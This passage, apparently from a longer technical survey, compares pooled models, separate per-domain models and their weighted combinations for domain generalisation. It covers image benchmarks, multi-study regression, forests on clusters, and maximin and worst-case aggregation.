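*Best sources forward* (Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2018) trains an extra branch to estimate the probability that an image came from each source. The method divides three quarters of the total weight among the heads in proportion to these probabilities and splits the rest equally. Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% therefore give weights of 68%, 16% and 16%. This resembles the domain-classifier version of the distribution-weighted rule, with some equal averaging as a safeguard.

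In *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) weighted the heads equally but changed the training. Each head learns from its own source's labels. The other heads also receive a strongly distorted copy of each image from that source, meant to imitate an unfamiliar domain, and their average prediction has to match the prediction of the source's own head. This trains their combined prediction on images from outside their own sources.

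In *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to confident heads. They measured confidence by the entropy Hₖ of head k's predicted probabilities, which is low when one label gets nearly all the probability:

wₖ = Hₖ^(−γ) / Σⱼ Hⱼ^(−γ)

With γ = 0 the weights are equal, and as γ grows the weight shifts to the most confident head. With γ = 1, two heads with entropies of 0.2 and 0.8 get weights of 80% and 20%.

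All three designs beat a pooled baseline on PACS:

| Design | Network | Pooled baseline | With separate heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mancini and colleagues | AlexNet | 67.1 | 70.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 86.7 | 88.5 |

The gains are between 2 and 4 points, small enough that differences in tuning could explain a good part of them. The baseline, by contrast, rises by almost 20 points from the first row to the last, mostly because of better networks.

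Mancini and colleagues copied their baseline from an earlier paper instead of tuning it alongside their own method. Their test of different mixtures of equal weights and domain probabilities, without fine-tuning the shared network, is a better comparison. Averaged over the four styles, accuracy was 65.3% with equal weights only, 65.7% with domain probabilities only, and 66.1% with the mixture they chose, so the gate adds less than one point here. Equal weights are also a natural stand-in for a shared model, because if each head is linear and the network adds up their scores before converting them to probabilities, the equal average is itself a single linear classifier.

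The main concern with Zhou and colleagues' result on PACS is that they strongly distorted the training images for their own method but not for the pooled baseline. Almost all of their gain comes from art paintings and sketches, and accuracy fell slightly on cartoons and photographs. They tested the effects of the separate heads and the distortions only on other datasets, with unlabelled target images available. Replacing the separate heads with a single one lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 60.1% on a reduced version of DomainNet, and from 96.5% to 95.0% on digits. Adding the distortions to a baseline trained only on the sources raised its average accuracy by 0.4 points, but its accuracy on sketches by 3.9. I take this as evidence that separate heads added about 1.5 points in that setting, and that the distortions may account for part of the gain on sketches in PACS.

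Zhang and colleagues came closest to tuning the methods equally. They used the DomainBed code and tried 20 random settings per method, but chose the settings using labelled images from the test domain. Their own method beat ERM by 1.1 points on DomainNet, where they trained it for twice as many steps. In a further test on PACS, they used default settings and chose models by accuracy on the source domains. The gain from separate heads was 2.6 points with a ResNet-50, 0.3 with a ResNet-18 and 0.8 with a vision transformer.

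All three designs predate ERM++, which is now the more relevant baseline. With a ResNet-50, ERM++ gets 89.8% on PACS, or 88.8% from the older standard starting weights. It uses no labels from the test domain and slightly exceeds the 88.5% of Zhang and colleagues. On DomainNet it leads by much more, 50.8% to 42.4%. The separate heads are ahead on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older data sets, with 80.5% against 78.0%. Separate heads could be added to the ERM++ recipe, which would be the fair test.

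Zhang and colleagues report that weighting their separate heads equally worked poorly, whereas Zhou and colleagues got good results with equal weights after training the heads as a group. There is no reason to expect a head trained on only one style to be useful on another, so either the weights or the training must compensate. Giving each source its own feature network as well as its own head seems to be worse still. On coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues got 64.8% this way, compared with 70.1% with shared features.

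Weighting predictors by their confidence is also risky. In the example of the two laboratories, with cut-offs of 1 and 5, a healthy patient from the second clinic with a reading of 4.5 is far above the first cut-off and only slightly below the second. If each predictor's confidence grows with distance from its cut-off, the first predictor will be more confident than the second, even though it is wrong. A classifier that recognises which clinic the reading came from would correctly choose the second predictor.

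*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) looks for regularities that hold in some domains rather than all of them. It uses a mixture of experts, a network with specialised parts and a gate that sets how much each part contributes. The texture of fur, for instance, helps to recognise a dog in photographs and many paintings but is missing from a line drawing. A method that keeps only what all styles have in common would discard it, but a pooled model can still use texture where it is present and outlines elsewhere. The idea is therefore a stronger argument against forcing features to be the same in all domains than against pooling.

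### What these benchmarks can show

The choice of benchmark favours pooling to some extent. NICO++, a 2022 collection of photographs grouped by setting, such as grass or water, came with measures of how much the inputs differ between domains (covariate shift) and how much the labelling rules differ (concept shift). The accompanying paper argues that a good test of domain generalisation has a large covariate shift and little concept shift. This is sensible for testing whether a model recognises objects in new surroundings, since no model can be expected to guess an arbitrary change in what the labels mean. But by the result of Zhu and colleagues, it also selects data on which knowing the domain cannot lower the best achievable error. The theory predicts that pooled and separate models will tie on such data, so a tie is little evidence about how they compare across hospitals or annotators whose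 labelling rules differ.

The second measure is also hard to apply across styles. No sketch is identical to a photograph, so the measure has the problem that Chen and Xia identified for inputs that no source contains. In practice, people judge that the rule is the same because they themselves can recognise the objects.

That judgement is not always right. Teterwak and colleagues show a picture from VLCS that could be labelled as a dog, a person or a chair, and whose official label is "dog". If the four data sets in VLCS label such pictures differently, then VLCS contains some concept shift. This might be why separate heads do comparatively well there, although nobody seems to have tested it.

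The clear exception in DomainBed is Colored MNIST, where concept shift is deliberate. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, each coloured red or green. One colour goes with the low digits 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. In the third, the association is reversed. When the third domain is the target and settings are chosen on the sources, ERM relies on the colour and is 10% accurate, far worse than guessing.

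Zhang and colleagues report that separate heads raise average accuracy on this task from 57.8% to 70.1%. Most of the gain comes from the two domains with the usual association. With the 90% domain as the target, accuracy rises from 71.8% to 86.7%. A predictor that ignores colour can get at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels do not match the digit's shape. The heads must therefore have used colour in the right direction, even though the association was reversed in one of the two sources. A single coloured digit gives little indication of which direction is right, so I suspect the heads used the right one largely because the settings were chosen with labels from the test domain. With the reversed domain as the target, both sources have the wrong association, and separate heads get 43.1%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

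The "unseen" domain may also have appeared in the pre-training data. Teterwak and colleagues sampled 200 pictures from each benchmark and searched for them in LAION-400M, a typical pre-training collection of 400 million captioned web images. They found near-exact copies of about 9% of the PACS pictures, 8% of those from Office-Home and 7.5% of those from DomainNet. A CLIP model is 96.1% accurate on PACS without any training on it, and 96.2% accurate after training on the source styles with ERM++. If training on the sources adds only 0.1 points, the choice between pooling and separating them can hardly make a difference.

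Training has more room to improve accuracy on the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita. The search found no copies of them, and without further training, CLIP identifies only 23.1% of the animals correctly. Training on the source cameras raises this to 59.5%.

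## Medical studies whose effects differ: merging the data or averaging the models

In the image collections, the labelling rule barely changes between domains, so there is little to gain from separate models. The rule differs more often between medical studies. For example, the same rise in a blood marker may go with a large rise in cholesterol in one study and a small one in another. Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction*, worked out when a researcher with several such studies should merge the data and fit one regression, and when to fit one regression per study and average their predictions. Each study is a domain, the regression fitted to the merged data is the pooled model, and the target is a new study.

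### Slopes that vary between studies

Guan and colleagues assume that the studies' rules scatter around a common rule. With a single predictor x, such as the marker, the outcome y of a patient in study k is

y = (β + γₖ)x + ε

Here β is the average slope over all the studies that might exist. The deviation γₖ, called a random effect, is drawn at random for each study from a distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The noise ε differs from patient to patient and has variance σ². If τ² is zero, all studies share one labelling rule and can differ only by covariate shift. The larger τ² is, the stronger the concept shift. The full model allows many predictors and a curved common rule in place of βx, and it can let only some coefficients vary between studies.

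The new study's slope also deviates from the average, by an amount drawn from the same distribution. A learner can therefore use the source studies to estimate how much slopes typically differ, but not whether the new study's slope will be steeper or flatter than average.

### Where averaging overtakes merging

Suppose x is normally distributed with mean zero and variance v, and each of K studies has n patients. Let Sₖ be the sum of x² over the patients of study k. Least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, gives study k an estimated slope bₖ with variance τ² + σ²/Sₖ. Least squares on the merged data gives

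b = (S₁b₁ + … + S_K b_K) / (S₁ + … + S_K)

With one predictor, merging the data produces a slope that is a weighted average of the separate studies' slopes. Merging gives more weight to studies in which the predictor varies more, while equal averaging gives each of the K studies a weight of 1/K. Both estimates are correct on average, so the one with the lower variance predicts better.

Sₖ/v follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so its mean is n, its variance is 2n, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(n − 2). For equal averaging, the mean of the reciprocal gives a noise variance of σ²/((n − 2)v) per study. For merging with many studies, the mean and variance of Sₖ/v give a sum of squared weights of (1 + 2/n)/K. The table compares the resulting variances, multiplied by K.

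| Method | Part due to differences between studies | Part due to noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal averaging | τ² | σ²/((n − 2)v) |
| Merging | τ²(1 + 2/n) | σ²/(nv) |

Merging has less noise but picks up slightly more of the studies' deviations. Its disadvantage in the first column is 2τ²/n, and its advantage in the second is 2σ²/(n(n − 2)v). Averaging therefore wins when

τ² > σ²/((n − 2)v)

The right-hand side is the noise variance of a single study's slope. Averaging is better once the true slopes vary more between studies than a single study's estimate varies by chance. With 40 patients per study and v and σ² both equal to 1, this *transition point* is a variance of 1/38, or 0.026, which is a standard deviation of 0.16 between slopes. Larger studies lower it, and so does a predictor with more spread, because a deviation in slope then changes the predictions more. The number of studies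 hardly affects it; for two studies of 40 patients, it is about 1/36.

### How much is at stake

In this example, the choice between merging and averaging makes very little difference. The between-study part of the slope's variance is only 1 + 2/40 = 1.05 times as large for merging as for averaging, so averaging can reduce the slope's total variance by at most about 5%.

The reduction in prediction error is smaller still, because both methods estimate only β, whereas the new study follows β + γ₀, where γ₀ is its own deviation. Suppose τ² is 1, far above the transition point, and there are twenty studies. The expected squared error for a new patient is then the sum of 1 from noise, 1 from the new study's deviation, and either 0.051 with averaging or 0.054 with merging from the error in β. The totals differ by about 0.1%. Even with unlimited source studies, the error would still be 2, while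 a regression on 40 labelled patients from the new study would reduce it to 1.03.

If part of the deviation comes from measurement, it may be possible to remove that part without labels. If one laboratory's units make every reading twice as large, its slope is half as steep, and dividing each study's readings by their standard deviation removes the difference, including for the new study. *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* recommends adjusting genomic studies for technical differences between batches of data before merging them. But the adjustment can also remove real differences. If the marker really varies twice as much among one clinic's patients, dividing by the standard deviation creates a difference in slope.

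The choice between merging and averaging matters more when there are many predictors relative to the number of patients. For P independent predictors whose coefficients all vary equally, the same calculation gives a factor of 1 + (P + 1)/n and a transition point of σ²/((n − P − 1)v). With ten predictors and 40 patients per study, averaging reduces the variance of the coefficients by up to 22% compared with merging, but when the studies do not differ, its variance is 38% higher.

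Unequal study sizes matter even more. With one study of 400 patients and four of 25 each, and again a single predictor, the merged regression gives the large study about 80% of the weight. The merged slope is therefore mostly that study's slope, including its deviation from the average across studies. With τ² equal to 1, the expected squared error in the new study is about 2.65 for merging and 2.21 for equal averaging. A shared regression that weights each study equally would remove most of this difference, so the difference is not an argument for separate models.

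### The best weights

Equal weights are not the best an average can do. For a single predictor, the weights that minimise the error are

wₖ = (1/eₖ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ), where eₖ = τ² + σ²/Sₖ

The term eₖ is the expected squared error of study k's slope as an estimate of β, so these are *inverse-error weights*. If τ² is zero, they are the same weights that merging uses. As τ² grows, the weights approach equality, because a study's true slope may then be far from β, however precisely it is measured. In the example with one large study, that study's weight falls from 80% at τ² = 0 to 50% at τ² = 0.01 and 21% at τ² = 1.

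With one predictor and known variances, this average is never worse than merging. With several predictors, merging is better when the studies barely differ, because an average must give all the coefficients from one study the same weight, even if that study estimates one of them well and another badly. The merged regression accounts for how much information each study has about each coefficient.

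These weights reward precision, not resemblance to the target, which the researcher has no way to judge in this model.

### The general result and its limits

The main theorem of Guan and colleagues covers *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to least squares. The penalty makes the estimates more stable but biases them towards zero. For any fixed weights and penalties, averaging predicts better than merging when the heterogeneity exceeds a threshold. They measure heterogeneity as the sum of the variances of the studies' deviations, divided by the number of predictors. The threshold is the extra noise and squared bias from averaging, divided by the extra sensitivity of merging to the studies' deviations. If some coefficients vary more than others, the theorem gives two thresholds. Merging is better below the lower one and averaging is better above the upper one,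 but the theorem doesn't establish which is better in between.

The bias makes the threshold harder to use because the threshold then depends on the true common rule, which the researcher has to estimate first. This happens with ridge regression or a misspecified model. A correctly specified least-squares model has no bias, so its threshold does not depend on the true coefficients. Bias also changes the best weights. A study gets more weight if its bias differs from those of the other studies, because the biases then partly cancel.

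Bias can also make merging the better choice, however much the studies differ. Suppose there are 100 independent predictors and 40 patients per study. Each study's data then cover only 40 of the 100 dimensions, so a regression with a very small penalty recovers on average only 40% of each true coefficient. Averaging a thousand such regressions removes the noise and the studies' deviations but still gives 40% of each coefficient. Three merged studies have more patients than predictors, and with more studies the merged estimate approaches the true average coefficients. Guan and colleagues conclude that merging predicts better whenever each study has fewer patients than predictors and there are enough studies. They left this case out of their formal results for large numbers of studies because they thought it unfair to averaging.

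*Hierarchical Resampling for Bagging in Multistudy Prediction* (Loewinger, Patil and colleagues, 2022) describes an option between merging the data and averaging one model per study. The method fits each model to an artificial study resampled from several real ones, then averages the models. Each model is therefore trained on more varied data than a single study offers, but the models still differ from one another.

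### Simulations and gut bacteria

Guan and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with four training studies and four test studies, each with 40 patients. They took the predictor values from real ovarian cancer data and generated the outcomes from a linear rule, with 10 predictors in one setting and 100 in another. At each level of heterogeneity they ran 1,000 replicates with five learners: least squares, ridge regression, the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero), a small neural network and a random forest.

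The transition points for least squares and ridge regression matched the theory, and those for the lasso and the neural network were similar. The random forest reached no transition point in the tested range. It also predicted much worse than the others, which is unsurprising with a linear rule.

With 10 predictors, averaging improved predictions only slightly beyond the transition point. All the methods predicted poorly when heterogeneity was high, which is unavoidable if none can recover the new studies' deviations. The lasso did best at each of the three levels of heterogeneity compared in detail. It even slightly beat a mixed-effects model, which estimates the common coefficients and the variation between studies together, although that model had the correct form of the rule. Many of the true coefficients were close to zero, so using a suitable learner helped more than choosing between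 merging and averaging.

They then tried the theory on real data, predicting women's cholesterol from their age and from genetic markers of gut bacteria in stool samples. In the first test, they split one Chinese study of 151 women into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. In the second, they trained on that study and a European study of 145 women, and tested on a third study with 32 samples from 13 women. The table compares the estimated heterogeneity in each test with the threshold for choosing between merging and averaging.

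| Test | Estimated heterogeneity | Threshold, least squares | Threshold, ridge | Better in the test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of one study | 0.005² | 0.266² | 0.050² | Merging |
| Different studies | 18.322² | 15.247² | 4.423² | Averaging |

The theory predicted the winner in both tests, for least squares as well as ridge regression. The first test is easy, because random parts of a single study share the same rule by construction. In the second, heterogeneity is estimated from only two studies, so the variance for each of the 21 predictors has to be estimated from a single difference between slopes. If the deviations are normal, a 95% confidence interval for such a variance runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. Combining the 21 predictors narrows this interval only if their coefficients vary by similar amounts. The least-squares threshold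 is 69% of the estimate, so that prediction could easily have been the opposite. The ridge prediction is safer, since the estimate is 17 times the threshold. But the test set is a single new study of 13 women, and its deviation may have favoured one method by chance.

### Boosting

Boosting repeatedly fits a simple learner to the model's remaining errors and adds a fraction of the result to the model. Shyr, Sur and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Study Boosting*, extended the transition point to boosting with ridge regression and similar linear learners. Guan and colleagues' result is the special case of a single full step. Fewer or smaller steps lower the transition point, so averaging starts to predict better than merging at a lower level of heterogeneity.

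The simulations used studies of 100 patients and confirmed the formula. Boosted decision trees, which the theory does not cover, had a transition point similar to that of boosted ridge regression. Learners that update one predictor at a time had an earlier one.

Shyr and colleagues calculate that, as heterogeneity grows without limit, the logarithm of the ratio between the two errors tends to −0.81, which would make the error of averaging 56% lower than the error of merging. This limit leaves out the new study's own deviation, even though that deviation grows at the same rate. If the four separate fits were unbiased, including it would shrink the reduction to about 20%. That reduction is still much larger than in the example with one predictor, probably because there are more predictors here and their distributions differ between the real data sets.

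The application to breast cancer is harder to interpret. Shyr and colleagues predicted tumour size from the activity of 40 genes, training on five studies with 643 patients in total and testing on four others. They report a heterogeneity of 0.043 and a transition interval from 0.020 to 0.026. The estimate is above the interval, so by their rule averaging should predict better. But they write that it is below the interval and that merging should therefore predict better for boosted ridge regression, as it did in the test studies. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the application contradicts the rule. The estimate is also somewhat arbitrary, because they chose at random which eight of the 40 genes could have effects that vary between studies.

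For boosted trees, averaging did better than merging on the same data. Cross-validation had stopped the boosting after one step in three of the five training studies, so three of the averaged models used only one gene each. Averaging can apparently work with very crude models, though the linear theory doesn't explain why it beat a merged model that used more genes.

### Forests trained on clusters of inputs

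A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the mean outcome of the training examples in each box. Forests are the main candidate for a learner that predicts better when fitted separately to each domain, even if all domains share one labelling rule.

*On Ensembling vs Merging* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2021) compares least squares and random forests under pure covariate shift, where the inputs differ between two training clusters but the same linear rule holds in both. For least squares, merging the data predicts better, as the model of Guan and colleagues implies for τ² = 0. The variance of the merged prediction is (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ) times that of the best average of the separate models' predictions, where γ is the number of predictors divided by the total number of examples. With 200 predictors and two clusters of 400 patients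 each, γ is 0.25 and the ratio is two thirds.

For a simplified kind of forest, their upper bound on the squared bias is twice as high for merging as for separate forests. A merged tree uses some of its splits to separate the clusters, while a tree trained on one cluster can use all its splits inside it. However, a higher upper bound does not prove that the actual error is higher. Every tree in the comparison also gets the same number of rounds of splitting, so the two separate forests together divide the inputs more finely. If only one input matters, a single extra round would cut the merged bound to a quarter and reverse the result. If ten inputs matter, reversing it would take nine extra rounds, each doubling the number of boxes into which a tree divides the inputs, so the advantage of separate forests is more substantial in that case.

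*Cross-Cluster Weighted Forests* (Ramchandran, Mukherjee and Parmigiani, 2021) goes beyond bounding the error and allows nonlinear rules. In its idealised setting, the root mean squared error of the separate forests tends to 1/√2 times that of the merged forest, a 29% reduction, whatever the number of clusters. Both theories assume that test points come from the same clusters as the training data, and that only the forest trained on a point's own cluster contributes to its prediction. The gain therefore depends on weights that vary with the input.

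In practice, Ramchandran and colleagues combine the forests with fixed weights from *stacking*, which regresses the pooled training outcomes from all clusters on the forests' predictions. The table shows how the typical error changed relative to a merged forest in simulations where an algorithm divided the training data into clusters of similar inputs.

| Number of clusters | 2 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
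| Equal weights | +12% | +44% | +68% | +89% |
| Stacked weights | −10% | −20% | −28% | −32% |

An example with one input may explain the contrast. Suppose y = x, and one cluster has inputs from −1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. A forest cannot extrapolate, so one trained on the first cluster predicts x below zero and 0 above it, while one trained on the second predicts 0 below zero and x above it. The sum of their predictions is correct across both clusters, but the equal average is x/2, which is too flat. With more clusters, the equal average becomes even flatter. Stacking can correct this because its weights only have to be nonnegative and can add up to more than one.

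If that is right, part of the gain has little to do with domains. Forests trained on random parts of the data and combined by stacking also beat the merged forest, though by less than forests trained on the estimated clusters did. A fairer comparison would stretch the merged forest's predictions in the same way.

Training a forest on each *true* cluster, the counterpart of one model per hospital, did not consistently beat the merged forest. The true clusters overlapped and each covered a wide range of inputs, whereas the algorithm's clusters were compact. The error kept falling until each forest had only about 35 to 40 of the 2,500 training examples. At that size, the method resembles local smoothing, which predicts from nearby examples, more than fitting one model per domain. *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners* (Ramchandran, Patil and Parmigiani, 2020) found that forests trained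 on whole studies can still beat a merged forest when the studies differ.

Ramchandran and colleagues used data from 513 brain cancer patients to predict the number of mutations in a tumour. Forests trained on clusters had 20 to 30% less error than a merged forest when the inputs were clinical and molecular measurements, and about 75% less when the inputs were the activity of 100 genes. Weighting the forests by cluster size did nearly as well as stacking, so the clusters themselves seem to have mattered more here than in the simulations. But in each of the 500 repetitions, the researchers drew the 100 test patients at random from the same 513. The results are good evidence for dividing a varied data set before fitting forests to it, but they do not test prediction in a hospital or study that contributed no training data.

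## Groups that disagree: choosing weights for the worst case

The random-effects comparison was based on the mean error of merging and averaging over new studies. A learner may instead want a rule that is of some use in every group. To build such a rule, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) proposed maximin aggregation, or *magging*, which fits one regression per group and combines the regressions with fixed weights, chosen to help the group that the combination predicts worst. Choosing the weights requires no information about which group the target resembles.

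### Explained variance and the maximin effect

Suppose that the inputs have the same distribution in every group, with covariance matrix Σ, and that inputs and outcomes have mean zero. In group g the outcome is y = xᵀb_g + ε, where the noise ε is unrelated to x. The *explained variance* of a coefficient vector b in group g is the drop in mean squared error compared with predicting zero for everyone:

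V(b, b_g) = E[y²] − E[(y − xᵀb)²] = 2bᵀΣb_g − bᵀΣb

*Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) defined the *maximin effect* as the vector b that maximises the smallest explained variance across the groups. Explained variance is negative if the predictions are worse than predicting zero.

With a single predictor of variance 1, the formula becomes 2b·b_g − b². The table applies it to two pairs of groups.

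| Slopes in the two groups | Rule | Slope used | Explained variance, first group | Explained variance, second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 3 | Equal averaging | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | Maximin | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| −1 and 3 | Equal averaging | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| −1 and 3 | Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For slopes of 1 and 3, equal averaging explains nothing in the first group. The maximin rule explains as much there as any rule could, but in the second group it explains only 5 units, compared with 8 for equal averaging. For slopes of −1 and 3, equal averaging does harm in the first group because it predicts a rise where the outcome falls. Any slope other than zero does harm in one of the groups, so the maximin rule predicts zero.

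### The point closest to zero

The possible weighted averages of the group coefficients form their *convex hull*, which for two slopes is the interval between them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the maximin effect is the point b* in the hull that minimizes bᵀΣb, the variance of the predictions. Magging therefore picks the weighted average whose predictions vary least. Averaging preserves an effect that is the same in all groups but can cancel effects with opposite signs.

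The proof has two steps. First, b*ᵀΣu is at least b*ᵀΣb* for every point u of the hull, because otherwise moving slightly from b* towards u would bring us closer to zero. The rule b* therefore explains at least b*ᵀΣb* in every group. Second, no other rule b can guarantee more. In a group with coefficients b*, the rule b would explain b*ᵀΣb* − (b − b*)ᵀΣ(b − b*), which is less than b*ᵀΣb*. That group may not exist, but the variance b would explain in it is a weighted average of what b explains in the real groups, so b explains no more than that in at least one real group.

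To find the weights, the learner solves a quadratic programme:

minimise Σ_g Σ_h w_g w_h b_gᵀΣb_h, with every w_g ≥ 0 and Σ_g w_g = 1

For slopes of 1 and 3, the objective is (w₁ + 3w₂)², so the first group gets all the weight. For −1 and 3, it is (−w₁ + 3w₂)², which is zero at weights of 3/4 and 1/4. In practice the learner plugs in the fitted coefficients and the observed covariance. The labels are used only to fit the separate models, since the weights depend only on the predictions.

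### What the guarantee covers, and its cost

For a fixed rule, explained variance is linear in the group's coefficients. If the target's coefficients are a weighted average of the source groups' coefficients, the variance the rule explains in the target is the same weighted average of the variances it explains in the sources. It therefore cannot be lower than the smallest of them. With source slopes of 1 and 3 and a target slope of 2, the maximin rule explains a variance of 1 in the first source and 5 in the second, so it explains (1 + 5)/2 = 3 in the target.

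The guarantee also holds for some targets outside the hull. In this example, the rule explains a variance of at least 1 for any target slope of 1 or more. The guarantee fails for slopes below 1, and for slopes below 0.5 the rule predicts worse than always predicting zero.

The maximin rule predicts less well than equal averaging when the target is typical. For a target slope of 2, it explains 3, while equal averaging would explain 4. If new groups resemble each source group equally often, then on average the maximin rule explains (b* − b̄)ᵀΣ(b* − b̄) less than the equal average b̄ does. This difference is 1 for both pairs of slopes in the table.

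Meinshausen and Bühlmann give a more extreme example with two independent predictors. The first has a coefficient of 1 in every group, while the second has a coefficient spread evenly between −4 and 6 across groups. The maximin rule uses only the first predictor, and its explained variance is 1 in every group. The pooled regression gives both predictors a coefficient of 1. Its explained variance averages 2 but ranges from −8 to 12.

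Adding a group never shrinks the hull, so the maximin effect stays the same or moves closer to zero. Bühlmann and Meinshausen present this as robustness, since no outlying group can make the predictions extreme. But it also makes the rule more conservative as groups accumulate. Suppose slopes are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so that about 98% of groups have a positive slope. A single negative slope among them makes the maximin effect zero, and the chance of at least one negative slope is 37% with 20 groups and 90% with 100.

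Sampling noise has a similar effect because it spreads out the fitted coefficients. If twenty groups share a true slope of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the smallest estimate averages 0.44. Magging would use that estimate, while pooling would give a slope close to 1. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2016), in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, found this bias in a simulation of 64 groups with identical coefficients. With 80 predictors and 100 observations per group, their 95% confidence regions contained the true maximin effect in none of 1,000 runs. With 200 observations per group, the regions contained it in every run. Magging therefore suits groups large enough to show real disagreement, and is a poor choice for many small groups that may not differ at all.

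### Recordings, exchange rates and company reports

Bühlmann and Meinshausen tested magging on 50 simulated recordings. Each contained the same signal, made of two frequencies, plus noise and seven interfering frequencies drawn at random from 100, with random phases. The equal average of the 50 separate fits, which here was identical to the pooled fit, looked little like the common signal. Magging matched the signal closely, judging from the plots.

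Equal averaging reduces the power of independent interference to about a fiftieth, so the interference must have been very strong for the average to fail. Random phases also cancel over many recordings, so the common signal is the best prediction for a typical new recording as well as for the worst case. The example therefore shows the benefit of magging in a setting where it does not worsen predictions on average.

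Meinshausen and Bühlmann ran two tests on real data, fitting a single coefficient vector directly to the worst-case (maximin) criterion. In the first, they predicted the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 60 recent price changes. They divided over half a million training observations into three consecutive periods. Ordinary least squares did well early in the training data and much worse on later test data, while the maximin fit performed about equally well in both.

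In the second test, they predicted the volatility of company shares from word frequencies in annual reports, using 3,000 reports for training and about 16,000 for testing. The maximin fits varied less than pooled lasso fits across random groups of 500 reports, and the two performed similarly on average. However, in both tests they rescaled the predictions to a standard variance before scoring them. The maximin rule loses accuracy partly because its predictions are too close to zero, and this scoring leaves out some of that loss.

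### Using the target's unlabelled inputs

Magging as described so far assumes that inputs have the same distribution everywhere. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, dropped this assumption for linear models by computing the maximin effect for the inputs of an unlabelled target population. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to any kind of regression model, including forests and neural networks. They assume that the target's labelling rule is some mixture of the sources' rules and maximise the worst-case explained variance over all such mixtures. The solution is again a weighted average of the source predictors f₁, …, f_K. Its weights minimise

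Σ_k Σ_l w_k w_l · E[f_k(x)f_l(x)]

where the expectation is over the target's inputs.

For example, suppose clinic A's model predicts an outcome of 3 for patients with a high marker and 1 for the rest, and clinic B's model predicts the reverse. If half of the target's patients have a high marker, the two models get equal weights. If 90% do, B's model gets all the weight, which raises the guaranteed explained variance from 0.8 with equal weights to 1.8. The method chooses B's model because it makes the more cautious prediction, 1 rather than 3, for most of the unlabelled patients, so the choice isn't evidence that the new clinic resembles B.

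A learner can use evidence about the target's labelling rule to restrict the allowed mixtures. If the target's slope is between 1 and 3, knowing that it is at least 2 raises the maximin slope from 1 to 2 and the guarantee from 1 to 4. In a simulation with four sources, Wang and colleagues used a few labelled target examples to narrow the range of mixtures. With 20 or 50 labels, the combined source models predicted better than a model fitted to the target labels alone, even without the restriction. With 100 labels, they did so only with the restriction. Restricting the mixtures based on a wrong guess made the predictions worse than not restricting them.

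They also predicted fine-particle pollution in Beijing from the weather, with five monitoring sites as sources and seven as targets. They scored each method by its explained variance at the worst of the seven targets. Across 16 cases, one for each season of four years, their method scored best in 15, and a pooled model was among the worst in most. The pooled model and the separate models both used boosted trees, so the comparison between them is fair. In the remaining case, a shared neural network trained for the worst source scored better than their method, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the learners differ.

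### One shared model trained for the worst case

That network was an example of *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which fits a single function f to minimise the largest error over the source groups:

min_f max_g E_g[loss(f(x), y)]

The usual algorithm, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss. These weights apply to training examples, and the algorithm produces one model rather than separate predictors to combine.

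Group DRO and magging can give the same answer if they use the same criterion. Wang and colleagues compare explained variance with squared error and with *regret*, which is a rule's error in a group minus the error of the best rule for that group. The table shows the slope with the best worst-case result when the groups have slopes of 1 and 3.

| Worst-case criterion | Equal noise in both groups | Noise variance higher by 4 in the second group |
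| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 2 | 3 |
| Regret | 2 | 2 |

Minimising the worst-case squared error gives more weight to the noisier group, although no model can remove its noise. Minimising the worst-case regret leads to equal averaging when there are two groups. For slopes of −1 and 3, this gives a slope of 1, which is worse than predicting zero in the first group. The case for magging over equal averaging therefore depends on treating "no prediction" as the baseline. This makes sense if a wrong prediction leads to a harmful treatment, but less so if the doctors must act on some estimate anyway.

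The choice between one model and several matters more when the groups have different inputs. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove that in that case the function with the best worst-case performance is generally not a fixed weighted average of the groups' own functions. In the earlier example, a shared function can be right on both inputs a and b, which is impossible for a fixed weighted average.

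Freni and colleagues built a forest for this setting by growing ordinary trees on the pooled data and then resetting the predictions in the leaves to minimise the largest group error. In a simulation with three groups that differed in both inputs and labelling rules, the squared distance from the ideal worst-case function was 2.25 for their forest, 4.48 for magging with forests, 6.97 for an ordinary pooled forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. The network was trained for the worst case but did worse than the ordinary pooled forest, so using a suitable learner mattered more here than worst-case training.

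*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) applies the shared approach to summarising data with a few directions. In an example with two domains and one direction, the pooled solution explains 0% of the variance in the worst domain, compared with 36% for the worst-case solution.

Separate predictors have an advantage when the learner has the target's inputs but not its labels. Training a shared model directly for the worst case on those inputs would require the labels they would have in each source domain. Each source's predictor can estimate those labels, but the estimates are reliable only where that source has similar inputs.

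### Classification and hybrid methods

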